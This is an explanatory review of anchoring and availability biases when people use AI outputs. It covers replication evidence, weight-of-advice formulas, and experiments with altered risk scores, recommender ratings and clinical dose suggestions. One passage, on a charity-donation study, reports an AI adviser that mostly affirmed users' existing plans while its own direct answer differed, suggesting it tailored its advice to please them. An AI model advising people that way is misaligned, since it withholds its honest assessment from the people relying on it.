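# Anchoring and availability biases in human-AI decision-making

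## What anchoring and availability are

Anchoring and availability are patterns in how people judge quantities and chances that they cannot look up. An anchor is a value or answer that a person sees before making a judgement, and anchoring occurs when the judgement shifts towards the anchor more than the information in it justifies. Availability is the habit of judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists have studied both since the early 1970s.

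Suppose an analyst has to estimate how many weeks late a supplier will deliver. When she opens the file, she sees an AI system's forecast of nine weeks. She reads the contracts and shipping records, decides that nine is too high and writes down seven. Without the forecast, she would have written four. Some of that three-week difference may be reasonable, since the forecast may reflect information that she missed. Anchoring is the part of the difference that this information doesn't justify.

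Now suppose a manager at another firm is deciding whether to buy a tool that schedules warehouse shifts. He turns it down after reading that week about a different company's chatbot, which promised customers refunds that the company did not owe. The reported failure is some evidence, but the chatbot was a different product doing a different job, and he can't get a base rate (how often an event happens among all the occasions on which it could have happened) from one story. If the scheduling tool looks risky to him mainly because the chatbot comes to mind easily, he is judging by availability.

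### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a wheel of fortune. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun the wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from the number. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65, even though the wheel gave no information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

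The anchoring index turns such a gap into a single figure. It is the difference between typical estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates shifted by as much as the anchors did. Here, each extra 10 points on the wheel added about 3.6 points to the typical estimate.

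The index measures the whole pull of an anchor, justified or not. For the wheel, all of the pull is bias. For a forecast from an AI system that is usually right, an index of 0.36 might be too high, or it might be too low. (Research on advice mostly uses a different measure, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers.)

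The choice of anchors also matters, because an absurdly high anchor inflates the fraction's denominator and can make a strong anchoring effect look weak. To avoid this, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, which keeps them well apart but within the range of what people actually guess. Using percentiles also lets researchers pool results from questions in feet, years and percentages.

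An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result, which was larger for the descending sequence.

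They thought that the same mistake affects judgements of risk. A person who starts from the small chance that any one part of a complex system fails will adjust too little, and so underestimate the chance that at least one part fails. If 100 parts each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### How well anchoring replicates

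The basic anchoring effect has held up well. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. On average, the anchors moved estimates by 0.825 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). That is a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology, and it stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

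However, the effect varied widely between experiments, and about 94 per cent of that variation reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. Effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, and when people only came across it in passing. The finding on random numbers casts some doubt on the wheel experiment, which remains the textbook case.

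Anchoring effects in the pooled literature were also smaller when people were paid for accuracy, but the evidence conflicts. The preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included a new experiment with 1,968 people and a preregistered analysis plan, in which incentives made no such difference. Tversky and Kahneman's payoffs had not reduced anchoring either. There is therefore little evidence that an employer could remove anchoring by offering a bonus for accuracy.

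Anchoring effects have replicated least well for incidental anchors, which people see but never have to think about. A 2008 experiment by Critcher and Gilovich suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Many Labs 2, which repeated well-known experiments across many laboratories, tested an incidental anchor from the same work. It found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original, according to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a database of replications. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) reports three more studies with the same method. They found no significant incidental anchoring, while the standard procedure, in which people first compare the quantity with the anchor,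 gave robust effects. Shanks and colleagues concluded that anchoring may require explicit thought about the anchor. If so, a number in the corner of a dashboard should have little effect on an analyst's judgment, much less than a forecast that the analyst has to accept or amend.

Anchoring results are less consistent for prices than for factual questions. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that an arbitrary number shifted how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries, as Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, also describes strong and consistent early findings followed by weaker, less consistent ones.

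Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing tests do not reliably measure how prone an individual is to anchoring. An organisation can therefore learn that its analysts as a group drift towards an AI system's figures, but it cannot yet identify the analysts who drift most and reassign their work.

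### Three explanations of the pull

**Insufficient adjustment.** Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later described this as a repeated check. For example, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, where water freezes. She checks whether 0 is plausible, decides that it isn't, and moves down. She repeats this until she reaches a value that seems plausible. If anything between −15 and −40°C would seem plausible to her, she stops near −15, the end of that range closest to her starting point.

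In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) express the loop as a formula with a step size, a pause between steps and a maximum number of steps. If a person takes a 3-unit step every two seconds, up to a maximum of four steps, they have moved 6 units after five seconds and 12 units after eight seconds or more. People with less time should therefore end up closer to the anchor.

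They tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no support for it in any of them. In one study, 180 participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was above or below a given number, which was half or twice the real length. Estimates on the key items averaged 1,567 km longer after the high numbers, but a two-minute limit on the whole task did not reliably widen the gap. In another, 368 participants estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. A time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but left anchoring unchanged. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

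The four tests have weaknesses. The people with the two-minute limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, and one study recruited 60 participants instead of the planned 100. Still, a sizeable effect should have appeared in at least one of the tests.

Some evidence does favour adjustment. In a price-negotiation task, Frech and colleagues had participants record each step they took, and the steps ran in one direction and grew shorter. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people stop early partly because they dislike adjustments that feel extreme. Its experiments used an openly random method, the last digit of each participant's phone number, to change what counted as extreme. Röseler and colleagues themselves want to keep the idea of adjustment but drop the assumption that people only move away from the anchor, since someone might overshoot and come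 partway back. A resource-rational version, in which people stop when more thought isn't worth the effort, also remains possible.

The selective accessibility account holds that an anchor changes which facts people have in mind, rather than giving them a starting point to adjust from. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a software project will take 14 months. The project lead considers whether 14 could be right and looks for reasons why it might be, such as a late hire or a dependency that slipped last year. When he then makes his own estimate, those facts come to mind more easily than reasons for a shorter schedule.

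Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, predicted from this that the anchoring effect should disappear if the estimation question alone would bring to mind the same facts as the anchor. They reported that result.

Later tests did not support the theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran four experiments using an earlier test that they regarded as the signature of the mechanism, and a fifth using a different method. None produced evidence for the mechanism. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, had people compare a target with an anchor and then name an example from the target's category. The theory requires the comparison to bring anchor-like examples to mind, but it did not. Röseler and colleagues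 consider the theory falsified. Harris and colleagues concluded more narrowly that some earlier tests rested on shaky theory and that researchers should stop using them for this purpose.

People may treat the anchor as a hint about the right answer. They do not know the figure themselves, and people usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so they infer, not necessarily deliberately, that the true figure is probably close to it. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a version in which people take the hint with little thought, and look for facts that agree with it only when they think harder.

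This explanation fits the replication record best. Numbers that are openly random, or that measure something else, are poor hints, and they tend to have weak effects as anchors. The explanation does not easily account for the wheel experiment, where participants watched the number being drawn at random. Röseler and colleagues note that many newer studies present the anchor as another participant's answer or don't say where it came from, and that their own house-cat study came close to an experiment on advice for that reason. Part of the average effect in the literature may therefore come from people making reasonable use of what looks like information.

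None of the three explanations covers every case, and more than one process may be at work. The dispute matters fairly little for predicting whether an AI system's answer will pull users' judgments toward it, because the answer usually concerns the very quantity in question, the user has to think about it, and it comes from a source that plausibly knows something. It is much more like the prosecutor's demand for a 34-month sentence that opens the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* than like a number from a wheel. The dispute matters a great deal for choosing remedies. More time should help if people stop adjusting too soon, a deliberate search for contrary facts should help if the anchor keeps people from thinking of them, and better information about the system's accuracy should help if people treat its answer as a hint.

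### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that judging frequency by ease of recall is usually sensible, because examples of common things tend to come to mind faster than examples of rare ones. It becomes unreliable when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Fame can make examples easier to recall and so make them seem more common. In an experiment first published in 1973, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it contained more men or more women. On each list, either the men or the women were more famous. For every list, participants wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. The way memory is organised has a similar effect. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with r than have r as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

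People can also judge number or risk by how easily they imagine cases they have never encountered. When asked how many two-person committees can be formed from ten people, participants gave a median estimate of 70. For eight-person committees, the median was 20. The answer is 45 in both cases, since each choice of two people leaves a group of eight, but small committees are easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of an expedition that seems very dangerous once someone has vividly described everything that might go wrong.

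They also suggested that seeing a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the local paper does, and that seeing an overturned car temporarily raises the perceived chance of an accident. They presented both effects as common experience and did not test them. Similarly, AI users see some errors for themselves and read about others.

The classic evidence on publicised risks dates from 1978, when Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur in the United States. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and to underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes, asthma and stroke. Availability is a natural explanation, since people hear more about dramatic deaths, but the researchers did not control what their participants had read. A person who remembered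 and counted cases accurately but got them all from the news would make the same errors, because the sample itself would be skewed.

The famous-names experiment has a related ambiguity. When examples come to mind easily, people usually also recall more of them, so either the feeling of ease or the number of examples could be driving the judgement. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking some participants to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. Those asked for twelve recalled more examples but rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, so the difficulty of recall affected their ratings more than the number of examples did.

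The reliability of that result is disputed. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog that scrutinises psychological research, reports rumours that laboratories had tried and failed to replicate ease-of-recall findings and had not published the failures. Its author became more doubtful after a talk by John Krosnick on a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample. This is weak evidence compared with thousands of pooled effect sizes, but it justifies caution about the claim that the feeling of ease itself drives the judgement. The broader point that people overestimate what they can easily recall does not depend on that claim. For the manager with the chatbot story, it makes little difference whether he is swayed by how quickly he remembered it or by its being the only case he knows.

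### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two other terms come up constantly in research on AI-assisted decisions.

Automation bias means following an automated aid's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (de Brito Duarte and Campos, 2024) associates it with mentally demanding decisions and with users who have little expertise.

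Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm, typically after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. De Brito Duarte and Campos use the term more broadly to mean dismissing an algorithm's decision merely because a machine made it.

Automation bias overlaps with anchoring but differs from it. Anchoring shifts an estimate toward the anchor, often only part of the way. The anchor can come from any source, and the shift can happen even when no evidence contradicts the anchor. The analyst who wrote down seven weeks rejected the AI system's estimate of nine, but she may still have been anchored by it. A radiographer who signs off a wrong AI reading without looking at the scan shows automation bias, but the reading did not shift her estimate because she never made one.

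Availability is a way of judging how often something happens. It can lead to algorithm aversion, the choice not to use a tool, when an easily remembered failure makes failures seem common. But aversion can also arise without availability. A person may know a tool's error rate exactly and still refuse to use it, perhaps because she wants a human to answer for the decision.

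## Telling anchoring apart from sensible use of an AI's advice

The analyst who wrote down seven weeks instead of four after seeing an AI forecast of nine may have been anchored, sensibly informed, or both. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that many anchors are reasonable starting points, such as the sale price of the house next door. We can't call the analyst's shift a bias without working out how far she should have moved.

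### Weight of advice

The weight of advice puts a number on such shifts:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the standard procedure, in which one person, the judge, records an estimate, receives a recommendation from an adviser and then records a final estimate. The weight given to the advice is 0 if the judge ignored it and 1 if the judge adopted it. The analyst's weight is (7 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.6, although nobody could have calculated it in practice because she never wrote down her initial estimate of 4.

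The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and erratic when the two are close. If someone starts at 100, hears 102 and settles on 105, her weight is 2.5, which probably reflects her second thoughts more than the advice. Averages can also mislead. In four experiments that Soll and Larrick reported in 2009, people picked one of the two estimates in close to half of cases and took the midpoint in about a fifth. A group with an average weight of 0.5 may therefore contain few people who moved halfway.

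Treffenstädt describes the tendency to give advice too little weight as one of the most robust findings in this research. People do this even when the advice is a statistical forecast that outperforms them and they get feedback on the outcomes. The two main explanations are that people know the reasons for their own opinion better than the adviser's, and that they overrate their own judgement. Some researchers have suggested that a person's first estimate also acts as an anchor, so that she adjusts too little toward the advice, but studies that compared the explanations found more support for the other two.

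### The best weight

Suppose a planner thinks a building job will take 100 days, and an AI system forecasts 150. Over many past jobs, both have been right on average, but the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 20 days and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose for now that the errors are independent, so the planner's error on a job doesn't help predict the AI's.

If she puts a weight of w on the forecast and 1 − w on her own estimate, the variance of her final error is

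(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

Raising w reduces the part of the error that comes from her and increases the part that comes from the AI. The total is smallest when

w = human variance / (human variance + AI variance) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

Her best final estimate is therefore 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 140 days. If she settles on 120 instead, her weight of advice is 20 / 50 = 0.4, half of what it should be. She is acting as if the AI's error variance were 1.5 times her own, when it is actually a quarter of hers.

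Independence is often unrealistic. The planner and the AI may both rely on the same optimistic schedule from a contractor, in which case they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, and σₕ and σₐ are the standard deviations of the human's and the AI's errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

If the correlation is 0.5, the weight on the AI's forecast is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1, so the planner should adopt the forecast outright. Her error then behaves like the AI's error plus extra noise, so mixing in her own estimate would only add noise.

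The table shows the standard deviation of her final error, in days, for different weights.

| Weight on the AI's forecast | Final estimate | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 150 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When a planner's errors are independent of the AI's, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 works much better than ignoring it, but worse than copying it. The best weighted average of the two estimates is more accurate than either ignoring the AI or copying it.

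At correlations above 0.5, the best weight in this example exceeds 1. At 0.8 it is 1.33, which would put the best estimate at about 167 days, beyond the AI's own forecast. This happens because the planner's error then tends to be an exaggerated version of the AI's, so the true figure is probably further from her estimate than the AI's forecast is. Few organisations know the correlation precisely enough to act on this, but a person who works from the same information as the AI, less accurately, has less reason to keep her own estimate.

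Now suppose the 150 came from a random number generator. The formulas no longer apply, because they assume an estimate that is right on average, and a random number isn't an estimate of anything. The best weight is 0. If the planner still moves from 100 to 120, her weight of advice is still 0.4, but all of it is anchoring.

An uncorrected bias in the AI lowers the weight a planner should give its forecasts. If the forecasts run 20 days too high on average and nobody has adjusted for this, the square of the bias (400) adds to the AI's variance (100), and the best weight with independent errors falls from 0.8 to 400 / (400 + 100 + 400), or about 0.44. A planner who noticed the bias could subtract 20 days from each forecast and go back to a weight of 0.8.

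These benchmarks apply only if the planner knows how accurate she and the AI are. If she has no track record for either and treats them as equals, a weight of 0.5 is sensible, even though it is too low in hindsight. A large disagreement also gives her some reason to check whether the AI has misread the job. With independent errors of 20 and 10 days, a gap of 50 days or more should occur only about once in 40 jobs.

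### Useless advice still has some pull

People can underuse good advice and still anchor on it. In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told participants that the advice they were about to see was useless. Participants still moved their estimates towards it, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. The best weight for useless advice is 0, so any systematic movement towards it is excessive.

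In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information as advice to some people and as an arbitrary anchor to others. People gave less weight to the anchors than to the advice, but the anchors still systematically affected their final judgements. How much people used the advice was related to how confident they felt, but how much they used the anchors was not, which suggests that people moved towards the anchors without regarding them as informative.

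The planner's weight of 0.4 may therefore have two parts, one from anchoring and one from her opinion of the AI. Suppose she would have given a weight of 0.1 to a number she knew was random. If the two parts add up, the other 0.3 reflects her opinion of the AI. Removing the anchoring would then make her estimates worse. Her weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, further below the 0.8 it should be, and the standard deviation of her error would rise from 12.6 to 14.3 days. An organisation that wants better forecasts should find out whether its staff give an AI too much or too little weight overall before it tries to reduce anchoring.

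### Altered risk scores

The most direct way to test an AI's influence is to change its output and see whether people's judgements change with it. Researchers did this with COMPAS, software that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

The first experiment used real COMPAS risk scores. In it, 225 online workers saw profiles of 40 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida. The workers gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. Each worker earned $1, plus $2 if more than 65 per cent of the predictions were correct. One group of 75 saw only the profiles, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with a warning that COMPAS might rate minority offenders as too risky.

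The scores made no significant difference to accuracy. The workers' predictions were right 54.2 per cent of the time without the scores, 51.0 per cent with them and 53.5 per cent with the scores and the warning. COMPAS was right 65.0 per cent of the time, so the workers would have done better by copying its predictions.

A follow-up with the same 40 profiles showed that the scores did influence the workers. The researchers subtracted three points from each COMPAS score for one group and added three for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. The workers' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores, a difference far too large to be chance. The two versions of a score were at most six points apart, so the anchoring index from these averages is at least 0.35. The researchers calculated an index for each defendant and averaged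 them, which gave 0.57.

The two results are compatible. A worker who raises a defendant's risk rating from 5 to 6 may still give the same yes-or-no prediction. Shifts towards the real scores will also make predictions more accurate for some defendants and less accurate for others, and these effects can cancel out. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss a large influence.

The follow-up does not show that the workers were irrational. They had no way of knowing that the scores were altered, and the real ones came from software that was more accurate than they were. Giving the scores some weight was justified, and we can't tell whether the workers gave them too much without error figures for both the workers and the software. The experiment does show how much protection a human check provides. When a score was wrong by three points, at least a third of the error carried over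 into the workers' ratings, which matters to the defendant however well the workers were reasoning.

The participants were not judges, who might rely less on a score. But legal training does not seem to remove anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The throw should have had no weight in the decision, but the average sentence was eight months after a high throw and five after a low one.

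### Altered recommendations

Ratings of films and television are a useful contrast, because people who have just watched a programme should know better than any system how much they liked it. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three experiments in which they altered the rating that a recommender system predicted for each person. The details are in an earlier version of the paper, in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* (2011).

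In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and told others 4.5, but both numbers were made up. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 after the low number and 3.48 after the high one. A control group that saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. Dividing the 0.70-star difference between the first two averages by the 3-star difference between the predictions gives an anchoring index of 0.23.

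The effect was about the same when the prediction appeared after the episode, so it probably didn't work by changing what people noticed while watching. More likely, people had a vague sense of how much they had enjoyed the episode, and the number affected how they turned that into a star rating. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the effect but did not remove it. They traced part of the effect to the prediction and the person's rating sharing the same scale.

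The researchers also told some people that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among these people, the gap between the high and low groups was only 0.25 stars, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that people took the system's quality into account, as they should if they treat the number as a hint. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups had only about 30 people each and the difference between the two gaps (0.70 and 0.25 stars) is only about 1.3 standard errors, going by the reported averages and standard deviations.

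Another experiment used a working recommender system. It selected a programme that each of 197 people had not seen and predicted how they would rate it. The researchers then raised the displayed prediction by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5, left it alone or showed none. To compare people who watched different programmes, they subtracted the system's real prediction from each person's rating:

| What people saw | Average rating minus the system's real prediction |
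|---|---|
| Prediction raised by 1.5 stars | +0.40 |
| Unaltered prediction | +0.13 |
| No prediction | +0.14 |
| Prediction lowered by 1.5 stars | −0.12 |

The unaltered predictions barely changed the average. A researcher who compared only those two groups would have concluded, as with the unaltered COMPAS scores, that the system had no influence. An accurate prediction is close to what people would have said anyway, so seeing it changes their average answer very little.

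In the last experiment, 61 participants each rated 50 jokes so that the system could predict their ratings, and then rated 40 more with the predictions on display. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of these predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. On average, participants' ratings shifted roughly linearly, by 0.35 stars for each star of alteration. Participants showed no sign of discounting the larger alterations, although none was big enough to look absurd.

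The best weight is probably small, so 0.35 seems too high, although the formulas can't settle this without a correct rating to check against. *You Know What You Will Like* found that people predict their own ratings of films they haven't seen better than recommender systems do, and someone who has already heard a joke has even better evidence for rating it. The prediction may still deserve some weight, because a person unsure whether a joke deserves 3 or 3.5 stars might reasonably treat it as a reminder of how she has used the scale before. But this seems unlikely to justify shifting her rating by a third of a star for every star the prediction is altered.

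The shift also affects the system, which learns from the ratings it has influenced. Ratings that move towards the predictions make the system look more accurate than it is, and they obscure the differences between users that it needs to make good recommendations. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) still lists this shift among the known problems with using ratings as data.

### Stated trust and actual influence

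How far people say they trust an AI seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them, though asking them would be much easier than altering the AI's output.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer exercise in which 86 intensive care doctors treated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw 16 cases, the first four for practice.

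The doctors worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one they saw only the patient's data. In another they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In a third they saw doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients. In the fourth they saw the AI's suggestion with a list of the five patient features that contributed most to it.

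| Added information | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for the AI's suggestions, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. The table counts shifts in either direction as positive, so ordinary differences between doctors will produce some apparent shift even if nobody is influenced. That may be why a shift of 70 ml an hour was not significant. The results don't show that doctors trust an AI more than they trust other doctors, because the AI gave a single dose while the other doctors' doses appeared as a spread, and the two often differed.

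Before the exercise, the doctors answered four questions about their attitude to AI. Their enthusiasm did not significantly predict how close their doses were to the AI's, with correlations of about −0.08 for both drugs. Doctors who found the explanations useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely either. The suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, even though they were generally lukewarm about the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 on average, and senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16.

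The comparison with attitudes has a weakness, because Nagendran and colleagues measured how closely each doctor followed the AI by the distance between her dose and the AI's. A doctor who would have chosen the same dose anyway has a distance of zero, even though the AI didn't influence her. To measure the AI's influence on individual doctors, the researchers would have needed the dose each doctor would choose for the same patient without the AI. The lack of correlation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that attitudes are irrelevant.

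The study can't show whether the doctors anchored, either. The researchers did not alter the AI's doses, and there is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so moving towards the AI's dose may have been a mistake or an improvement.

In the intensive care study, people with little enthusiasm for an AI still changed their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

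Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations). They also found its advice more convincing and were slightly more likely to say it had changed their minds. But there were no statistically significant differences in average donations between participants who talked to the AI (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40).

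One explanation is that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same amount. When they named one, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. If both influenced people equally, donations in the two groups would match however much people trusted the AI. This doesn't explain why neither group gave more than the people who had no advice. The AI may have gone along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had evidently moderated its advice in conversation.

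The experiment gives good reason to doubt that higher trust in an AI leads to different decisions, but less reason to conclude that the advice affected no one. The statistical evidence for no difference between the AI group and the group without advice was weak, and an average can stay the same while some people move up and others move down. Randomly assigning participants to receive an AI suggestion of either £20 or £60 would test the effect of the advice much better.

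Neither study implies that beliefs about an AI are irrelevant. In the television experiment, telling people that a recommender was unfinished appeared to reduce its influence on them. Perhaps specific information about a system's reliability affects how people use it, while a general liking for AI does not. Either way, a survey showing that staff are sceptical of a new tool is not good evidence that it won't sway them.

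### Designing a test for anchoring

To show that people anchor on an AI's output, an experiment needs altered or uninformative outputs, a group that works without the AI, and a benchmark for how much weight the output deserves. None of the experiments on risk scores, recommendations, doses or donations had all three, and none calculated how much weight the output deserved.

The building planner's firm could run such a test on completed jobs, where it knows the true durations. One group of planners would estimate the durations without the AI. The firm would then use their errors and the AI's to calculate the two variances and the correlation, and from these the best weight. Suppose the best weight is 0.8, as before.

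The firm would then give other planners the AI's forecasts, adding 20 days to some and subtracting 20 from others at random. Planners and the AI often agree with good reason, because they have read the same documents, and random assignment separates this agreement from the forecast's influence. Nothing else about the job changes between the two versions of a forecast, so any systematic difference in the planners' final estimates must come from the forecast. The versions differ by 40 days, so if the estimates differ by 16 days on average, planners are giving the AI a weight of 16 / 40 = 0.4, which is too little. If they differ by 36 days, the weight is 0.9, which is too much. The firm could also ask planners how accurate they think the AI is, to find out whether they give it too much weight because they overrate it.

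Another group would see numbers they know are random. The benchmark weight for these numbers is 0, so any consistent movement towards them is anchoring, even if the same planners give the real forecasts too little weight.

Moving forecasts by 20 days in either direction complicates the benchmark, because it makes the AI less accurate and lowers the best weight from 0.8 to about 0.44. For planners who know only the AI's normal track record, 0.8 is still the fair standard. But planners who see the true duration after each job can learn that the forecasts have become unreliable, and one who cuts her weight to 0.44 is then using the AI correctly.

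## Time pressure and how far people move from the AI's answer

Working out how far to move from an AI's answer takes time. An analyst with forty files to clear may reasonably stop early, even if that leaves her too close to the AI's figure.

### When stopping early is the best policy

Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, treat estimation as a series of small steps. A person starts at the anchor and considers a slightly different value. She is more likely to move to it if it seems more plausible than her current value, so most steps improve her estimate, but some make it worse. After enough steps, her starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, so she does best to take the number of steps that best balances expected error against time spent. Lieder and colleagues find that this number is very small, which leaves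 her final estimate closer to the anchor than it would be if she took more steps.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI system forecasts that a building job will take 150 days. With unlimited time, a planner would weigh the forecast properly and settle on 110. Each step of adjustment away from the forecast closes a fifth of the remaining gap and takes £20 worth of her time, and each day of error costs her firm £10.

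The first step closes 8 days of the gap, which is worth £80. The seventh closes 2.1 days, worth £21, which is slightly more than the step costs. The eighth would close only 1.7 days, worth £17, which is less than it costs, so she should stop after seven, at about 118 days. Her time and the remaining error then cost £224 in total. If she took 15 steps, she would get within 1.4 days of her ideal answer, but the total cost would be £314. If her time were worth twice as much, she should stop after four steps, at about 126 days.

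The 8-day gap between 110 and 118 is due to anchoring, but the drawbacks of removing it would outweigh the benefits. Lieder (2020) makes a similar argument about availability and concludes that neither bias shows people are fundamentally irrational.

In this account, people choose roughly how many steps to take based on how harmful errors usually are to them and how valuable their time usually is. The older idea is that they stop at the first plausible value. The account also covers anchors that come from someone else, such as an AI's answer.

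In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested whether people adjust less when they are penalized for taking longer. Online participants saw a bus timetable, some past departure times and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would get on a bus. In some rounds, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, though there was no deadline.

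In one experiment, participants first said whether a passenger would depart before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. Their estimates then moved, on average, 37.2 per cent of the way from the anchor to the actual departure time when there was no penalty for taking longer, and 28.2 per cent when they lost points for it. In another experiment, where participants had to find their own starting points, the averages were 50.7 per cent without the penalty and 31.0 per cent with it.

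These percentages measure adjustment only indirectly. The actual departure times were partly random, so even an ideal predictor would not have matched them. Someone who hurried and guessed a typical delay every time would also appear to adjust very little, even without starting from an anchor.

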